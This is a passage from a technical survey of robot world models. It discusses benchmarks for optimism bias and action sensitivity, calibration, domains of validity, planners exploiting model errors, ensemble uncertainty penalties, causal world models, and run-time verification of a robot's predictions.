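| Model | Input | Tasks completed with normal actions | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion weights | Commands | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, further trained on one robot | Commands | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion weights | Commands | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, further trained on one robot | Commands | 92.0 | 12.8 |
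| Cosmos-GR1, 2 billion weights | Commands | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion weights | Commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that optimism bias is pervasive and that larger models don't reliably have less of it. They also conclude that further training on successful demonstrations improves normal predictions without teaching a model what failure looks like. After this training, for example, the smaller DreamDojo's task completion rose from 14 to 92 per cent, but its score for failure preservation halved.

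However, the automated judge measures something slightly different from the definition. It compares the videos for the normal and altered actions at seven late moments and checks whether the object is in roughly the same place or state. If it usually is, the model counts as optimistic, even if both videos show a failure. That could easily happen with a model like the smaller DreamDojo, which completes only 14 per cent of tasks with normal actions. Conversely, a model that produces two different but incoherent videos is scored as preserving failure. Yang and colleagues warn against treating Wan 2.1's low bias as a sign of reliability, because its videos are often too poor to show a recognisable success. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether a model responds to a changed action than of how often it predicts success.

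The judge agreed with human annotators in 87.8 per cent of 294 clear cases. The test of failure preservation seems to have used only about 39 cases per model, since eleven of the twelve scores are exact multiples of 1/39. Differences of less than about 20 points could therefore be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also assume that every altered action fails. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested this kind of assumption by executing the same types of altered actions, at various strengths, on LIBERO's Goal section. Of 1,680 altered sequences, 1,196 still succeeded. They used a different robot and different strengths, so their result doesn't invalidate the earlier scores. But a tester who doesn't execute the altered actions may penalise a model for correctly predicting success.

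In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had a real Franka arm pick up and place a cup, using both successful movements and altered ones that failed. For each failed movement, they compared a video model's last predicted image with recordings of a success and a failure. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, the model's prediction was closer to the success in 27 of 30 cases. When the training also included altered actions and their real results, the number fell to 10, and to 12 for a second copy of the model.

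A simulator can also reproduce a controller's overall success rate while getting individual attempts wrong. If the real arm tips the cup in three of ten pushes and the simulator predicts falls in three other pushes, the rates match but six of the ten predictions are wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) reports that across seven world models, agreement on success rates did not ensure that a model reproduced why a controller fails or the conditions in which it begins to fail.

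### Measuring the response to a changed action

Optimism tests ask whether a large change turns success into failure. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a finer measure. They start the robot twice from the same state, once with the original action and once with a slightly different one, and record the difference Δ between the two resulting states. The model's predictions for the same two actions differ by Δ̂. The error, which they call the action-perturbation metric, is

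AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

A perfect response to the change scores 0, no response scores 1, and a score above 1 is worse than no response. For a single quantity, such as distance, AP is the difference between 1 and the gain that Kim and colleagues measured in VLA probes.

Suppose a slightly longer push really moves the cup 12 centimetres instead of 10, so that Δ is 2.0 centimetres:

| Prediction | Original push | Longer push | Average position error | AP |
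|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response too weak | 10.0 cm | 11.5 cm | 0.25 cm | 0.25 |
| The same, with a constant 5 cm offset | 15.0 cm | 16.5 cm | 4.75 cm | 0.25 |
| No response | 11.0 cm | 11.0 cm | 1.0 cm | 1.00 |

The offset cancels because it affects both predictions equally. The last model has a much smaller position error than the one before it, but a planner can't use it to choose between the two pushes. A low AP isn't sufficient either, since a 5-centimetre offset is too large for a planner that has to stop the cup on a mark.

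Gaggar and colleagues applied the metric to TD-MPC2, the planner that combines latent rollouts with a value estimate. They kept its image encoder fixed and retrained only the part that predicts the next latent, using 100,000 steps of simulated data each time. One training set covered the workspace in a uniform grid, another contained only successful demonstrations, and the third contained the same kind of demonstrations with random noise added to each action. A linear probe converted the latents into the positions of the gripper and the object.

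The tests used 34,400 altered actions for each of two tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg. Only the first action was changed, by 0.2 units, and these are the errors five steps later:

| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |
| Demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Demonstrations with noise | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
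| Probe on real images | – | 0.37 | – | 0.19 |

Noise in the training actions reduced AP by 14 per cent for pushing and 46 per cent for the peg. In the peg task, the model trained on plain demonstrations did worse than one that ignored the change. One would expect this if a model had seen only one sensible action in each situation. The last row gives the probe's error on latents of real images instead of predicted ones, so part of every other AP score comes from the probe.

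In this table the same model is best at predicting both states and responses, although Gaggar and colleagues argue that designers will often have to choose between accuracy in one and accuracy in the other. However, the ranking depends on how far ahead the models predict. For pushing, the model trained with noise had a worse AP than the one trained on plain demonstrations after one step (1.31 against 0.76) and after ten (1.31 against 0.97).

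The metric requires two real outcomes from exactly the same state, which only a simulator can provide. If a person puts the cup back half a centimetre from where it was, the measured difference could be 2.5 or 1.5 centimetres instead of 2.0. A perfect model would then score 0.20 or 0.33. Xu and colleagues could run their cup test on a real arm because success and failure are less sensitive to small errors in the reset.

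For models that output video, Co, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSimProbe*, built five tests from more than 18,000 simulated cases. Three concern the robot's motion and two concern contact:

1. The first test makes a small and a large change to one part of an action and compares how much each alters the video. If the small change has a quarter of the large one's effect in the simulator but half in the model, the score is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.67. Because only the ratio counts, a model whose responses were all ten times too weak would still get full marks.
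2. The second replays actions from a different task, so the arm moves in ways that make no sense for the scene, and compares its motion with the simulator's directly.
3. The third uses actions from several human operators and from controllers at different stages of training, to see whether the model preserves their hesitations and corrections or smooths them into a standard movement.
4. The fourth arranges for the gripper to miss, for example by moving the object, and checks that the object stays still in the video. The arm has to move, or a frozen video would pass.
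5. The last asks a vision-language model to identify the type of interaction in the video, such as a push, a drag or a knock-over.

Co and colleagues tested six models and found that they followed actions less faithfully the further those actions departed from ones typical of the task. In a preliminary look at the videos, the models rarely missed a contact that should have happened. Far more often, they showed an object moving although nothing had touched it. This error resembles optimism bias, but the fourth test detects it without anyone judging whether the task succeeded. *PrimeSim* describes a newer simulator and reports that it scored best among six models on all but one of the benchmark's measures in LIBERO.

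### Whose predictions the tests measure

Most of the models in these benchmarks are stand-alone simulators that do not control a robot. When Duan and colleagues replayed π0.5's actions, they measured what GE-Sim 2.0 and the other simulators predicted. π0.5 may have predicted a different outcome or made no prediction. Even the predictors that Gaggar and colleagues retrained did not select the actions in the test episodes.

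Cosmos Policy, one of the WAMs that Hong and colleagues tried to steer, is an exception. The same network outputs actions, future images and a value that should be high when the task will succeed. Xu and colleagues gave it action sequences whose real outcomes they knew. On LIBERO's Goal section, the value was above 0.5 for 79 per cent of the failed sequences and about 70 per cent of the successful ones. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.497, no better than chance.

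Yet the same controller completed 98.4 per cent of tasks in that section. Its success rate reflects only the actions it chooses, whereas the test used altered actions. The controller can therefore perform very well even if its predictions about altered actions are uninformative.

After training that included altered actions and their results, AUROC rose to 0.743, and the share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30 per cent. With equal amounts of data, training on altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the values of successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for training on new failures by the controller itself. An altered demonstration starts from the same situation as a successful one, so the model has to use the action to tell them apart.

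### Whether predicted probabilities are right

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if events it gives a 30 per cent probability happen about 30 per cent of the time. A tester can estimate the probability a video generator gives to an event, such as a cup falling, by running the generator many times with different random seeds and counting the videos in which the cup falls.

When outcomes are partly random, comparing one generated video with one real execution can favour an optimistic model over a perfectly calibrated one. If the cup stays upright in 70 per cent of real pushes at 9 centimetres, a perfect simulator would show it upright in 70 per cent of its videos. A random video would then match a random execution with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, whereas a model that always showed the cup upright would match with probability 0.7. Some of the mismatches in a benchmark that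 replays each recording once may therefore be due to chance, although chance has little effect on the outcome when the gripper is empty.

Calibration alone doesn't make a prediction useful. The earlier 2.5 per cent forecast, an average over 95 low pushes and 5 high ones, is calibrated on those demonstrations but cannot help a controller choose between the two pushes. A better measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of a fall and y is 1 if the cup falls and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and they depend on both calibration and how well the predictions distinguish between actions. On the demonstrations, the constant forecast scores 0.024 and the correct probabilities for each push score 0.020. The choice of test actions can greatly affect this gap. With equal numbers of high and low pushes, the scores are 0.148 and 0.110, a gap nearly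 ten times as large.

Overly pessimistic value predictions are no better than overly optimistic ones. On LIBERO's long tasks, Cosmos Policy's value was above 0.5 for only 2.5 per cent of failures, but also for less than 1 per cent of successes, so the low figure for failures does not show that optimism bias has been cured. Xu and colleagues do not treat the value as a calibrated probability. In training, the value of a success shrinks with the number of steps remaining, so in a long task even a certain success may score below 0.5.

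*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) addresses calibrated uncertainty for controllable video generators, but the survey by Wang and colleagues still lists calibration among the field's open problems. Calibration is difficult partly because checking it takes many real trials. If the model predicts a 90 per cent chance that a cup will stay upright after a push, and the true figure is 70 per cent, ten pushes may not reveal the error, because the cup will stay upright at least nine times with probability 0.15. Rare accidents take far more trials to detect. If a push tips the cup one time in a hundred, the probability of seeing no falls in 100 trials is 0.37, and it takes about 300 trials to reduce that to 0.05.

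## Where the model stops being valid

Three hundred pushes without a fall are good evidence about one cup on one table, pushed in one way. They are much weaker evidence about a wet table or a different arm. A transition model's *domain of validity* is the set of conditions in which its error stays within a tolerated bound ε:

|P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a,b,φ)| ≤ ε for every next state s'.

Here b is the robot's body and φ stands for physical properties that a camera image doesn't show directly, such as weight and friction. Four kinds of shift can take a robot outside the domain:

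| Shift | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New state | The cup stands half over the edge of the table | No training data cover a push there |
| New action | The arm pushes at 11 cm after training only on low pushes | No training data cover this push |
| New body | A technician fits a fingertip 4 cm shorter | The command that touched the cup at 5 cm now touches it at 9 cm |
| Changed physics | Water halves the friction coefficient to 0.15 | The tipping limit rises from 10 to 20 cm, above the rim, but the cup may slide past the mark |

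More data from the same robot could extend the model to new states and actions, because the dynamics are the same as in training. A new body or changed physics alters the dynamics, so even a model that was perfect in training will be wrong unless it can detect the change, for example from how the cup moved at the last push.

A change in conditions can make one of a model's predictions wrong without affecting another. For example, the tipping limit d/(2μ) doesn't depend on the cup's weight, so a heavier cup of the same shape tips at the same height, but a weak arm may not move it as far. Success rates don't show where the model stops being valid. Tang and colleagues' WAMs did better on altered scenes when their actions had access to a generated future, but that doesn't show that the generated future was accurate.

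### What successful demonstrations leave open

Suppose a dataset contains 100 pushes at 3 centimetres, all of which left the cup upright. Two models give these probabilities of a fall:

| Model | Push at 3 cm | Push at 11 cm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Training usually favours the model that gives the recorded outcomes the highest probability. Both models give them a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, because the calculation doesn't use the entry for 11 centimetres. Model B is right, since 11 centimetres is above the tipping limit, but the two models would still tie after a million more low pushes. A network's prediction for the high push depends on its design, its random starting weights and whatever it learned from other tasks.

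Leaving out failures can do more harm than leaving out actions. If people push at 9 centimetres ten times and the cup falls three times, a dataset of successes contains only the other seven pushes. The best-fitting probability of a fall is then 0 instead of 0.3, and more data of the same kind would only make the model more confident in the wrong estimate.

### How a planner finds the errors

Such errors matter more when a planner uses the model, because the planner picks the action with the best predicted result. V-JEPA 2-AC scores 8,000 candidate actions before each movement. Suppose a model wrongly gives one candidate in 1,000 a perfect score. An action chosen at random would have this false score 0.1 per cent of the time. But among 8,000 independent candidates, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent, and the planner will choose such a candidate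 unless a good one scores equally well. A search that draws new candidates around the best old ones will then sample more actions near the error.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same problem in planners that repeatedly adjust an action sequence in whatever direction improves the predicted result. Nothing keeps the sequence close to expert behaviour, so the model ends up in latent states that were rare or absent in its training data. Its errors then grow as the planner rolls it forward.

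Researchers had considered the cross-entropy method, which samples candidate plans, comparatively robust to model error. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found that its search can also end in plans that exploit the model. The experimenters executed the plan from every iteration of a single search without replanning, because replanning can correct a bad plan and so hide the problem. The paper also cites a case from Boney and colleagues in which further search lowered the true return while the predicted return stayed high.

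Restricting the search only partly stops the planner from exploiting the model. Clipping the actions removed some of the exploiting plans but not all. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that samples around the action the robot's own policy proposes, and says this reduces exploitation without eliminating it. However, a planner that stays close to the policy's usual actions may miss the unusual movement that a difficult situation requires.

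### Penalising disagreement

An *ensemble* is a set of models that engineers train on the same task from different starting weights, and often on different samples of the data. Where the data determine the answer, the models should agree. Elsewhere they may differ, as models A and B do about the push at 11 centimetres. An engineer can subtract this disagreement from the reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

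where u is the standard deviation of the models' predictions and λ sets the size of the penalty. Here are the penalised rewards for three options:

| Option | Mean reward | Disagreement | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar low push | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| Untried high push | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.59 | −3.40 |
| No push | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the arm tries the high push. With a moderate penalty, it tries the low push, and with a very large penalty, it does nothing.

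Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) saw this pattern with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in *Offline Robotic World Model*. They trained walking policies entirely inside a learned model with five predictors. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but often collided or failed to walk when tested on the real dynamics. With λ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still or made small, ineffective movements. Setting λ to 1 worked well.

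They also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware, though they give a video instead of a success rate. The recordings came from an expert controller and contained no falls, so the penalty had to keep the new policy close to ordinary walking. That is easier than predicting what happens outside ordinary walking.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested whether the disagreement in this system tracks the model's real errors. The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 predicted steps, but it was far too small. If it matched the size of typical errors, about 68 per cent of errors would be smaller than one standard deviation. Only 16 per cent were after one step, and 4.6 per cent over 100 steps.

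A larger λ can't correct this shortfall because it grows with the number of steps predicted. Matching the errors would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 over 100 steps. Singh traces the growth mainly to how the released code runs the ensemble. The code feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors at every step, so their separate errors never build up. When each predictor continued from its own output, coverage rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. The predictors also share most of their network, which limits how much their predictions can differ. Fully separate networks did better but still underestimated their errors.

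Singh used data from one robot with one gait on flat ground and trained no policy, so the shortfall's effect on a real robot's performance is unknown. The good ranking also may not carry over to unfamiliar conditions. If five models were trained only on dry tables and the camera can't detect water, they may all make the same wrong prediction about a wet table. A penalty for disagreement therefore protects against errors in new states and actions much better than against errors from hidden changes in physics.

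### Testing unfamiliar actions

Broader data can reduce the errors themselves. To find out how far a model's validity extends beyond demonstrations, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, built WorldEcho, a benchmark with 1,750 action sequences for 50 simulated two-armed tasks. A simulator executes every sequence to obtain the true result, including failures. The sequences fall into five categories:

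- *Demonstrated actions* repeat an expert's movements from the original starting state.
- *Cross-state replays* apply an expert's movements to a different starting state.
- *Local perturbations* slightly alter an expert's movements.
- *Policy rollouts* use actions from a trained controller.
- *Feasible-space samples* come from the whole range of movements that the robot can make.

The score combines the look of a predicted video with the motion of its grippers. A separate network estimates each gripper's position and orientation in the predicted and true videos. For a pair of frames, the discrepancy is

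d = √(w_p²‖p̂ − p‖² + w_R²θ²),

where p̂ − p is the difference in position, θ is the angle between the orientations, and the weights w_p and w_R put both on one scale. An alignment procedure pairs up frames so that a movement isn't penalised heavily for being slightly early or late. The average discrepancy over the pairs is the *raw error*. The *gated error* equals the raw error if the video passes four visual checks, for image quality, smooth motion, visible grippers and intact arms. Otherwise it is 0.3. Suppose nine videos have a raw error of 0.02 and a tenth fails a check. The average gated error is (9 × 0.02 + 0.3)/10 = 0.048, and more than half of it comes from one video.

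Chen and colleagues trained six world models on expert demonstrations only. For every model, the gated error was 0.022 to 0.048 metres higher on the four off-expert categories than on demonstrated actions (with rotation converted to distance). Raw error rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the rate of visual failures rose by 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points. Each failure counts as 0.3 in the gated error, so the extra failures could account for at most about 0.010 to 0.021 metres of the increase. The models therefore also predicted the wrong motion in videos that looked fine.

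The benchmark measures only the robot's motion. A video in which the arm moves correctly but a cup that should fall stays upright could get a perfect score. The model may therefore be valid over a narrower range than WorldEcho suggests, because models tend to predict objects less accurately than arms.

### What broader data and paired actions add

Chen and colleagues then trained the same six models on a wider mix that included all four kinds of off-expert action. They compared them with their own model, WorldSync. These averages cover all five categories:

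| Model | Gated error, expert data | Gated error, wider data | Raw error, wider data | Visual checks passed, wider data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.0379 | 0.0293 | 0.0210 | 97.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.0551 | 0.0445 | 0.0127 | 88.8% |
| Cosmos 3 | 0.0989 | 0.0799 | 0.0419 | 85.1% |
| DreamDojo | 0.0313 | 0.0237 | 0.0151 | 97.0% |
| Motus | 0.0708 | 0.0371 | 0.0292 | 97.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 0.0572 | 0.0446 | 0.0340 | 96.1% |
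| WorldSync, pretrained on robot data | – | 0.0228 | 0.0180 | 98.2% |

Training on wider data helped every model. But the added data and the off-expert tests come from the same four kinds of action, so the result shows that the models' validity now extends to those kinds. It doesn't show how the models would handle others.

WorldSync's lead is less secure because it depends on the penalty for failed visual checks. Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest raw error but failed these checks more often. If failures are spread evenly over the tasks, lowering the penalty from 0.3 to 0.2 would put DreamDojo slightly ahead of WorldSync.

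WorldSync adds two training objectives to the wider data. In the first, an extra module, needed only in training, predicts the grippers' future movement from the network's video activations, which pushes those activations to represent the effect of the command. The second uses pairs of sequences with the same starting image and different actions. It trains the model to make its two predictions differ in the same way as the two true futures, so a model that ignores the action does badly even if both of its videos look plausible.

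In a test on ten tasks, wider data alone reduced raw error from 0.0314 to 0.0204, and adding both objectives reduced it further to 0.0138. The objectives therefore reduced error beyond what wider data achieved alone, at least for this network.

Other developers also add data from situations that a controller or planner is likely to reach. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* repeatedly retrains the model on trajectories that the planner produces. In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fill each training batch with different actions from only a few tasks, and use failed attempts to train the network that scores predicted outcomes. They also limit imagined rollouts to two consecutive chunks of actions because errors build up. Their controllers beat earlier methods by at least 35 percentage points on three real tasks, including packing a backpack, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of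 the more varied data.

### Improving real robots inside a learned model

A policy that practises inside a world model can exploit the model's errors, much as a planner does. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce an existing method, VLAW, which alternates between updating the world model and training the policy on imagined attempts. On a simulated task, the policy's success rate fell from 59 to 46 per cent after one round and to 14 per cent after two. In a different task, they found that some imagined videos showed a cup being lifted and emptied, although the same actions in the simulator left the cup where it was. A policy trained on such videos learns to make movements that don't work.

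They therefore added two filters. One keeps only imagined attempts that appear to make good progress, and the other removes many whose motion doesn't match the commands. In the first round of a simulated test, the filters kept 553 of 3,000 attempts from WorldSync and 452 of 3,000 from Ctrl-World.

With these filters in place, Chen and colleagues compared WorldSync with a version of Ctrl-World trained on expert data. They used four real tasks and three robots. Each success rate, in per cent, comes from 25 trials:

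| Task | Before | After training in Ctrl-World | After training in WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups (two rounds) | 48 | 56 | 68 |
| Packing a box | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 76 | 84 | 96 |
| Putting pens in a holder | 72 | 64 | 88 |

Chance could explain the gap on any one task, but averaged over all four, the rates are 59 per cent before training, 61 with Ctrl-World and 78 with WorldSync. The 17-point difference between the two models is more than twice its standard error of about 6 points. WorldSync probably helped the robots more, but it differs from Ctrl-World in its data, training objectives and underlying network, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

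### Why new environments require more than new goals

Broader data extend the range where a model is valid one case at a time. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what a controller must have learned if it can adapt to almost any change in its environment. The paper represents the environment as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and a shift as an intervention that changes one or more variables. It proves that if a controller is optimal under every shift in a large set, then for almost all such environments its decisions determine the graph and its probabilities for all variables that affect the reward.

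The proof relies on finding the point at which a decision changes. Suppose a robot has to guess, without looking, whether a tray is wet. Trays are normally wet with probability p, which is unknown to the investigator. The investigator tells the robot that someone will first pour water on the tray with probability q. The tray is then wet with probability q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal robot starts guessing "wet" when this exceeds one half. If the switch comes at q = 0.375, then p = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2. Mixing interventions in this way for every variable reveals the rest of the model.

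If the controller falls short of the best possible reward by at most δ, the recovered probabilities are approximate, with an error proportional to δ when δ is small. The recovered model may also miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies under these shifts.

The theorem concerns decisions that don't influence the environment, such as the guess about the tray, so it doesn't cover a robot that pushes cups. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions change the environment. The theorem also requires robustness to so many shifts that no current robot comes close to handling them all. Richens and Everitt expect a controller that handles fewer shifts to reveal only part of the causal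 model.

A causal model contains more than a transition model. Richens and colleagues demonstrate this with two variables, X and Y, that belong to the same state. Let X be whether a tray is wet and Y whether the cup on it is wet. After some action, the probabilities are:

| | Cup wet | Cup dry |
|---|---|---|
| Tray wet | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tray dry | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Water on the tray may wet the cup (X → Y), so that the cup is wet with probability 0.8 when the tray is wet and 0.2 when it is dry. Or a leaking cup may wet the tray (Y → X), so that the tray is wet with probability 0.8 when the cup is wet and 0.2 when it is dry. Both explanations give the same four probabilities. A controller that plans with these probabilities can choose the best action for any goal without knowing which explanation is right.

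Now suppose that someone keeps the tray dry with a cloth. The chance of a wet cup falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if the tray was wetting the cup, but stays at 0.5 if the cup was leaking. To decide whether to grip the cup more firmly, the robot now needs the causal direction, which the transition model does not specify. If drying the tray were one of the robot's own actions, the transition model would include its effect on the cup.

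For this reason, even a perfect transition model extracted from a controller's choices under many goals may fail when someone else changes the environment. A controller's success at new goals is evidence of how well it plans in a familiar environment, so an auditor needs separate tests for changes to that environment.

### Refitting after fine-tuning or a change of robot

A probe has its own domain of validity. Richens and colleagues point out that investigators fit probes to a particular controller and environment, and may have to refit them if the weights or the inputs change. They did not test this, but Kim and colleagues' drawer probe became far less accurate when the inputs changed so that the drawer and the arm no longer moved together, although the network's weights stayed the same. But Pan and colleagues' terrain probes retained some accuracy in new simulated environments.

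There is less direct evidence about changes to the network's weights. Fine-tuning could rearrange a network's activations without removing any information. Suppose the activations are h = (tilt, distance), and a probe reads the tilt with weights w = (1, 0). If fine-tuning swaps the two numbers, the old probe outputs the distance instead of the tilt, while a new probe with w = (0, 1) recovers the tilt exactly. Testing the old probe and a refitted one on the same new recordings would distinguish this case from a real loss of information. Xu found that probes for mass did worse on VLAs than on the vision-language models those VLAs came from. This suggests that robot training changes what a probe can read, but it doesn't show whether an old probe would still work.

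Refitting the probe doesn't show whether the updated controller *uses* a prediction, so interventions also need repeating after an update. When Wang and colleagues added a module to Fast-WAM and retrained it, its actions began to depend on information about the future that had hardly affected them before. Methods based on choices or Q-values have no probe to refit, but fine-tuning can change both, so an earlier extraction describes only the earlier controller.

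A new robot may need a different action format. For a robot with dexterous hands, Chen and colleagues had to replace the single number for each gripper's opening with 22 joint positions per hand. WorldSync's training data also included demonstrations of the real target tasks, so its success on three robots isn't evidence that a world model works on a new robot without retraining. Even among robots with two arms and grippers, GE-Sim 2.0's lead over other models was much smaller on the robot that least resembled those in its training data.

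Small differences in timing can also make predictions less accurate. Singh found that the code for evaluating the ANYmal model paired each state with the command from one step, or 20 milliseconds, too early. This mistake alone raised the error of one-step predictions by 55 per cent. A replacement motor that responds 20 milliseconds later could cause a similar mismatch, even if the robot looked the same.

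## Checking predictions while the robot works

A motor that responds 20 milliseconds late will soon leave the cup somewhere other than where the model predicted. A robot can detect this if it keeps its predictions and checks them as it works. This procedure, called run-time verification, has four steps:

1. Before moving, the controller stores its planned actions and the outcomes it predicts along the way.
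2. The robot executes part of the plan.
3. A verifier compares a new observation with the outcome predicted for that moment.
4. The robot continues with the plan, makes a new one or stops.

Checking predictions while the robot works, unlike running an offline benchmark, tests the predictions behind the robot's own movements under its current conditions. It can also save time by showing when the robot doesn't need to plan again. V-JEPA 2-AC repeats its 16-second search after every movement, even if that movement went exactly as predicted.

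### Surprise and danger

A *surprise* is an outcome that differs from the prediction, while a *danger* is an outcome that does harm, and either can occur without the other. If the model predicts that the cup will slide 10 centimetres and it slides 8, the outcome is a surprise but not a danger. Now suppose that a glass stands behind the cup and the planner scores plans only by the cup's distance from the mark. If the model correctly predicts that the cup will push the glass off the table, the arm will still go ahead, and the glass will fall as predicted and break.

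Detecting danger therefore requires a separate rule, such as "no glass within 5 centimetres of the edge". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes monitors that check such explicit rules from those that rely on indirect signs of error. It also distinguishes monitors that look only at past measurements from those that forecast violations. With an accurate model, the arm could apply the rule to the glass's predicted position and stop in time.

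Task failure is different again. An arm that freezes halfway has failed, but it may have endangered nothing.

### Deciding when to replan

*When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifier to Motus, a WAM that here plans up to 64 actions at a time and predicts the images that should accompany them. At each check, the verifier receives the predicted images up to that moment, the real image, the predicted images still to come, the remaining actions, and Motus's encoding of the instruction. The verifier's connections follow the order of events, so it can use earlier actions but not later ones when it processes a predicted image. It outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and Motus makes a new plan if the confidence is below 0.5.

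Each check takes 0.015 seconds because only the real image is new. An alternative method takes 1.9 seconds because it has to generate new actions for comparison.

The verifier is a trained classifier, not a measure of the distance between two images. Wang and colleagues trained it on good plans from demonstrations and successful runs, and on bad plans from failed runs and from demonstrations they had corrupted, for example by reversing the gripper commands or adding noise to the second half. It can therefore learn to ignore prediction errors that don't harm the plan. With a simpler check that compared only predicted and real latents, the robot succeeded in 85.4 per cent of simulated runs with randomised scenes, below the 87.4 per cent it achieved with 64-action plans and no checks.

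The simulated results below cover 50 RoboTwin tasks in randomised scenes, and the real ones cover six tasks on a two-armed Unitree robot:

| Method | Simulated success | Planning calls | Real success | Planning calls | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 actions per plan | 85.7% | 5.47 | 65.8% | 25.44 | 84.4 s |
| 64 actions per plan | 87.4% | 1.68 | 61.7% | 6.38 | 38.8 s |
| Up to 64, with verifier | 88.2% | 1.69 | 75.0% | 6.60 | 41.1 s |

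Wang and colleagues report that their system needs 69 per cent fewer planning calls than 16-action plans in simulation and 74 per cent fewer on the real robot. Almost all of this reduction comes from the longer plans, since unchecked 64-action plans need just as few calls. On the real robot, the verifier raised the success rate by 13 percentage points over unchecked plans. If each task had 20 trials, as the rounding of the results suggests, this gain is a little more than twice its standard error. The gain of 0.8 points in simulation could be due to chance.

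On five hard simulated tasks, 76.4 per cent of runs succeeded with the full verifier, compared with 74.0 per cent when plans were not checked. The success rate was slightly below that baseline when the verifier lacked the predicted images (71.6 per cent) or the real image (72.4 per cent). The verifier therefore seems to be of no use unless it has both, although the standard error of these differences is almost 3 points.

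Wang and colleagues also checked the verdicts against matched simulated runs in which the robot carried on whatever the verdict. These runs failed 77.8 per cent of the time when the verdict was to replan and 31.6 per cent of the time when it was to continue, though some of the failed runs in the second group may have gone wrong only later.

### Choosing among several futures

A comparison with reality is possible only after the robot has moved. Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *World-Coherent Decoding*, use past mismatches to choose a better plan before the next movement. They work with LingBot-VA, a WAM that first generates a future and then finds actions to match it. Generation is partly random, so the same image can lead to a sensible future or to one containing objects that don't exist. Their method has five steps:

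1. The WAM generates several futures from the same history, each with its own actions.
2. Each candidate receives two scores, v for how improbable its future is according to the WAM itself, and a for how much its actions changed while the network was generating them.
3. The robot executes the candidate with the lowest combined score, λv + (1 − λ)a, after both scores have been put on a common scale.
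4. The program compares the predicted latents with the real ones. Their average squared difference is the mismatch, b.
5. A small network learns to predict b from features of the generated future. Once it has enough examples, its prediction replaces the improbability score v.

The weight λ also responds to the latest mismatch:

λ = λ₀ × min(1, b̄/b),

where λ₀ is the usual weight and b̄ is the average of earlier mismatches. If the last future was off by twice the average, λ halves and the next choice depends more on the actions.

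With a well-trained WAM, the method raised the success rate on the hard version of RoboTwin only from 91.55 to 92.28 per cent. With a WAM trained on fewer randomised scenes, it raised the rate from 55.8 to 60.9 per cent overall, and from 30.0 to 46.4 per cent on the longest tasks. Picking at random among several generated futures gave 53.5 per cent, so the gain comes from how the method chooses among them. Most of the gain seems to come from learning from past mismatches, because the learned predictor alone reached 59.3 per cent. The evidence from a real Franka arm is only qualitative. For example, under coloured light the method completed a hammering task that the WAM failed on its own.

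Zhang and colleagues also found that runs with larger early mismatches failed more often. In the quarter of runs with the smallest early mismatch, 4.9 per cent failed, compared with 21.2 per cent in the quarter with the largest. But 79 per cent of runs in the latter group still succeeded, so stopping the robot after every large early mismatch would mostly interrupt runs that would have succeeded. Their method has no option to stop, and executes the best-ranked candidate even if every candidate is bad.

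### Failure detectors for VLAs

Most VLAs produce no predicted image to compare with the real one. Researchers instead train a small network to estimate from the VLA's activations whether the current attempt will fail. This network can work even if the VLA predicts nothing, for example by detecting that the gripper has closed without grasping anything.

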